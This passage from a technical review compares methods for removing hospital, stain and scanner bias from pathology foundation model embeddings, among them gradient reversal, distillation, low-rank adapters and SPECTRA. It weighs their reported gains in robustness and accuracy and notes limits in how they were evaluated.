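*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A method that removes everything related to the site code would therefore also remove information about cancer type.

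### Training against a hospital detector

Adversarial training can remove a signature that is more complicated than a shift in the average. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, places a small trainable network, the adapter, after a frozen encoder. It works as follows:

1. The adapter turns the encoder's embedding f into a new embedding z.
2. One classifier predicts the disease from z, and another predicts the hospital.
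3. Both classifiers learn from their errors in the usual way.
4. Between the adapter and the hospital classifier sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes z on unchanged, but when training sends corrections back, it reverses their direction.
5. After training, the user discards the hospital classifier and keeps the rest.

The corrections that would have helped the adapter reveal the hospital now make it hide the hospital. In effect, the adapter tries to minimize

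L(disease) − λ × L(hospital)

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets how much hiding the hospital matters. Zhang used a λ of 0.5, chosen on validation data to lower hospital prediction while keeping disease accuracy high.

The experiment used slides of ductal and lobular breast cancer from four TCGA hospitals. The table shows AUCs for some of the 11 models.

| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Disease, before | Disease, after |
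|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| UNI | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MUSK | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| TITAN | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Hospital prediction fell to near chance for most models. The AUC for disease fell slightly for eight of the 11 models, by at most 0.02, which is within the variation between test folds.

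The test was easy in some ways, though. Zhang kept only tiles that CONCH had confidently matched to the slide's diagnosis, about a tenth of those sampled, which removed the difficult ones. He also balanced diseases and hospitals, which avoids the danger described above. If 80% of one hospital's tiles showed a disease and 20% of another's did, the disease alone would identify the hospital 80% of the time. The adapter could then reduce the detector's accuracy to 50% only by hiding the disease too.

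All four hospitals appeared in both training and testing, so the table has no results for a hospital outside the training data. A later paper on the same method, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that disease classification held steady or improved, particularly on data from outside the training domain.

The adapted embeddings may still contain hospital information despite the low hospital scores, because an adapter can defeat the detector it trained against and still leave information that a new one could find. Training a new detector on the adapted embeddings would be a stricter test, but the 2025 paper doesn't describe doing this.

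### Learning from a larger encoder

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. In a simple version, the teacher receives a tile x, the student receives an altered copy x′, and training minimizes the squared distance between their embeddings:

L = |student(x′) − teacher(x)|²

The student has to ignore the alteration to match the teacher, so it can become more stable than the teacher. For example, H0-mini has 86 million parameters and H-optimus-0, the encoder it learned from, has more than a billion, but H0-mini found matching tiles across scanners more often in PLISM.

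The student's advantage depends on the test. In the July 2026 comparison *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the two encoders have nearly the same robustness index, 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-optimus-0. H0-mini predicts gene activity less well (a correlation of 0.396 against 0.415) but scores higher on the slide-level tasks of Patho-Bench (56.7 against 54.4). H0-mini was not trained on PLISM's images, but it was trained on TCGA slides, and some of PathoROB's tiles come from TCGA.

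*DistillPath* (Kaspar, 2026) separates the effects of stain and scanner. H0-mini placed the right tile among its five closest matches about 80% of the time after a change of scanner, but only 22% after a change of stain and 11% after both. Distillation also raised a much smaller encoder's combined PLISM score, which averages similarity and retrieval, from 0.307 to between 0.447 and 0.495, depending on the teacher. H0-mini scored 0.540. The student that did best on ordinary classification was not the most robust, so a laboratory can't pick a robust student by its classification accuracy.

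### Small adapters and strong color changes

Retraining a whole encoder is expensive, and on a small data set it may forget what it learned from a large one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems by freezing each matrix of weights W and adding a small correction:

W′ = W + A · B

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 1,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers.

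In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) adapted Phikon and Virchow2 without labels. They used DoRA, a variant of low-rank adaptation that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They trained each encoder to give matching outputs for differently altered views of the same tile, with any hue and large changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and blur.

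The images were lung cancer slides from TCGA, a Norwegian hospital and a German hospital. Bøe and colleagues tested whether the embeddings still grouped by source by sorting tiles into 200 clusters and measuring purity, the share of tiles that came from their cluster's most common source. Purity fell from 0.986 to between 0.567 and 0.596 for Phikon, and from 0.632 to between 0.501 and 0.573 for Virchow2.

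They give the ideal score as one third, which assumes that the three sources contribute equally. But TCGA supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides, and each slide contributed 100 tiles. Unless they balanced the sources, perfectly mixed clusters would score about 0.49, so the best Virchow2 result may be close to the best possible score.

Each adapter was trained on only one of the three collections, so the other two were new to it, although Phikon's original training had included TCGA slides. In a brief trial with Phikon, weaker color changes mixed the sources less, which supports the idea that the strong changes mattered.

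Low purity alone doesn't show that the encoder still detects disease, because sources would also be well mixed in embeddings with no useful information. Bøe and colleagues conclude that their method keeps biological information. When they looked at the clusters, tiles seemed to group more by tissue and less by color than before. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital.

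### Pulling matched tiles together

A network can learn which differences to ignore from images of the same tissue taken under different conditions, without simulated variation. SPECTRA (November 2026) uses PLISM for this. It trains low-rank adapters inside the encoder with a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of two images of the same spot together and pushes those of different spots apart.

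Take a tile from scanner 1 and two candidates from scanner 2. One candidate shows the same spot, with a similarity of s₊ to the first tile, and the other shows a different spot, with a similarity of s₋. The loss is

L = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

The constant τ, which SPECTRA sets to 0.07, determines how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If the encoder gives the matching tile a similarity of 0.80 and the mismatched tile 0.87, perhaps because the stains look alike, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the match to 0.90 and lowers the mismatch to 0.76, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

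The mismatch is necessary. If training only pulled matching tiles together, the encoder could succeed by giving every tile the same embedding.

Each tile has one match and 899 mismatches. All 900 candidates share the same scanner and stain, so the network has to use the tissue to find the match. If the match were the only candidate from scanner 2, the network could find it by recognizing the scanner.

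SPECTRA trained on 50 combinations of stain and scanner and held back the other 41, each of which included a stain or scanner absent from training but showed tissue that was also used in training. It then tested seven encoders on pairs of held-back combinations by having them find the matching tile among 256 candidates. Their accuracy rose from 75–98% to more than 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains.

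*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports similar gains for ten encoders, including five that SPECTRA also changed. The table gives PathoROB's robustness index, averaged over three data sets.

| Encoder | Original | July 2026 method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
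| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The SPECTRA scores in this table are somewhat flattering because the SPECTRA team acknowledges using PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They stopped after only 100 to 200 steps, so a small adjustment was enough. Nobody outside the company Waiv can judge the July method this way. According to the SPECTRA paper, the July preprint still had no methods section in September, so it doesn't disclose the training data or how Waiv chose its settings. Waiv also runs Histoboard, a public leaderboard that includes PathoROB, according to BIFOLD.

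According to the July paper, its training never used the five Dutch centers in PathoROB's Camelyon data. Before fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings for this data partly matched the medical centers (a score of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance) but didn't match tumor and normal tissue (0.00). After fine-tuning, the score was 0.01 for centers and 0.67 for tissue. This is strong evidence that the effect carries over to new centers. The effect varies by encoder, though, and the older Phikon reached an index of only 0.24 on the same data.

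### Does accuracy survive the retraining?

The July method raised the average slide-level score for all ten encoders, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall. SPECTRA raised the average AUC over 38 slide-level tasks for all seven of its encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. These tasks were not used to decide when to stop SPECTRA's training, so the results on them are better evidence than its PathoROB scores.

The July paper reports "no observed trade-off", which holds for its overall rankings but not for every result. H0-mini became less accurate in all three kinds of tile classification test. Calibration got worse for five of the ten encoders and improved for the other five. With SPECTRA, it got worse for four of seven. Changing scanners can already shift a model's probabilities, and fine-tuning can shift them too, so a fine-tuned encoder may need a new decision threshold even at a hospital that keeps its old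 scanner.

After retraining with SPECTRA, accuracy on TCGA-Uniform, a set of tiles from TCGA, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. The original encoders may have been using the site to guess the cancer, in which case the lower score is a better measure of how well the encoders recognize cancer from tissue. Or the retraining may have removed useful information about the tissue. The SPECTRA team say that their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating the test with preserved-site cross-validation could help. If the decline disappeared, that would suggest the original encoders had relied on the site.

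Training on matched images makes an encoder less likely to discard signs of disease along with stain and scanner effects. Two scans of one slide show the same tumor, so training the encoder to ignore their differences doesn't directly teach it to ignore the tumor. Differently stained tiles from neighboring sections are riskier because the sections contain different cells, so some of the differences are biological. The tissue in the PLISM dataset also comes from a single institution, so it offers little variety in fixation or patients.

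### Steadier predictions for whole slides

Hospitals can get some of the same benefit without changing the encoder. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, a February version of the Oslo study of rescanned colorectal slides, with slightly different figures, added two terms to the training of the slide-level model. One is a contrastive loss on tiles, with the same tissue on another scanner as the match and other patients' tissue as mismatches. The other is the squared difference between the predictions for two scans of the same slide:

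Total loss = ordinary loss + w × (contrastive loss + squared difference)

If two scans get scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the squared difference is 0.04. Training needs slides scanned on at least two machines, but the finished model needs only one scan per patient.

For six of the eight encoders, two images of the same patient in the British chemotherapy trial originally received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. With the extra terms, agreement rose above 95%, and survival predictions were about as accurate as before or better.

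The gain was larger for predicting whether early cancers had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, agreement rose from 83% to 97% and the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Accuracy improved significantly with all eight encoders. Perhaps scanner differences had interfered more with this task because the tissue gives only weak evidence of spread.

This study also gives the most direct evidence of a trade-off between stability and accuracy. As Henriksen and colleagues raised the weight w, both improved at first, but past a certain point accuracy fell while stability kept improving. That makes sense, because a model can be perfectly stable by giving every patient the same score. The researchers chose w on a separate set of patients, and the best values ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task, so a hospital can't simply copy a published value.

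### Do the corrections help pathology assistants?

None of these studies tested a correction inside a pathology assistant. Zhang's results for CONCH, MUSK and TITAN come closest. These models learned from text as well as images, but Zhang trained classifiers on their embeddings instead of asking for written answers. GLMP uses a language model, but its output is an embedding for a classifier.

Stain normalization would be the easiest method to try, because it changes the image before the model receives it. A researcher could ask the same questions about the original and normalized images and count how many answers change.

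Replacing the encoder is harder because an assistant's projector and language model were trained on the old encoder's output. Even a more robust encoder may produce vectors that they handle badly, so developers would probably have to retrain the projector and check the answers again. The robustness scores for SPECTRA also come from one embedding per tile, while LLaVA-type assistants use hundreds of separate patch vectors, which can change even when their average stays stable.
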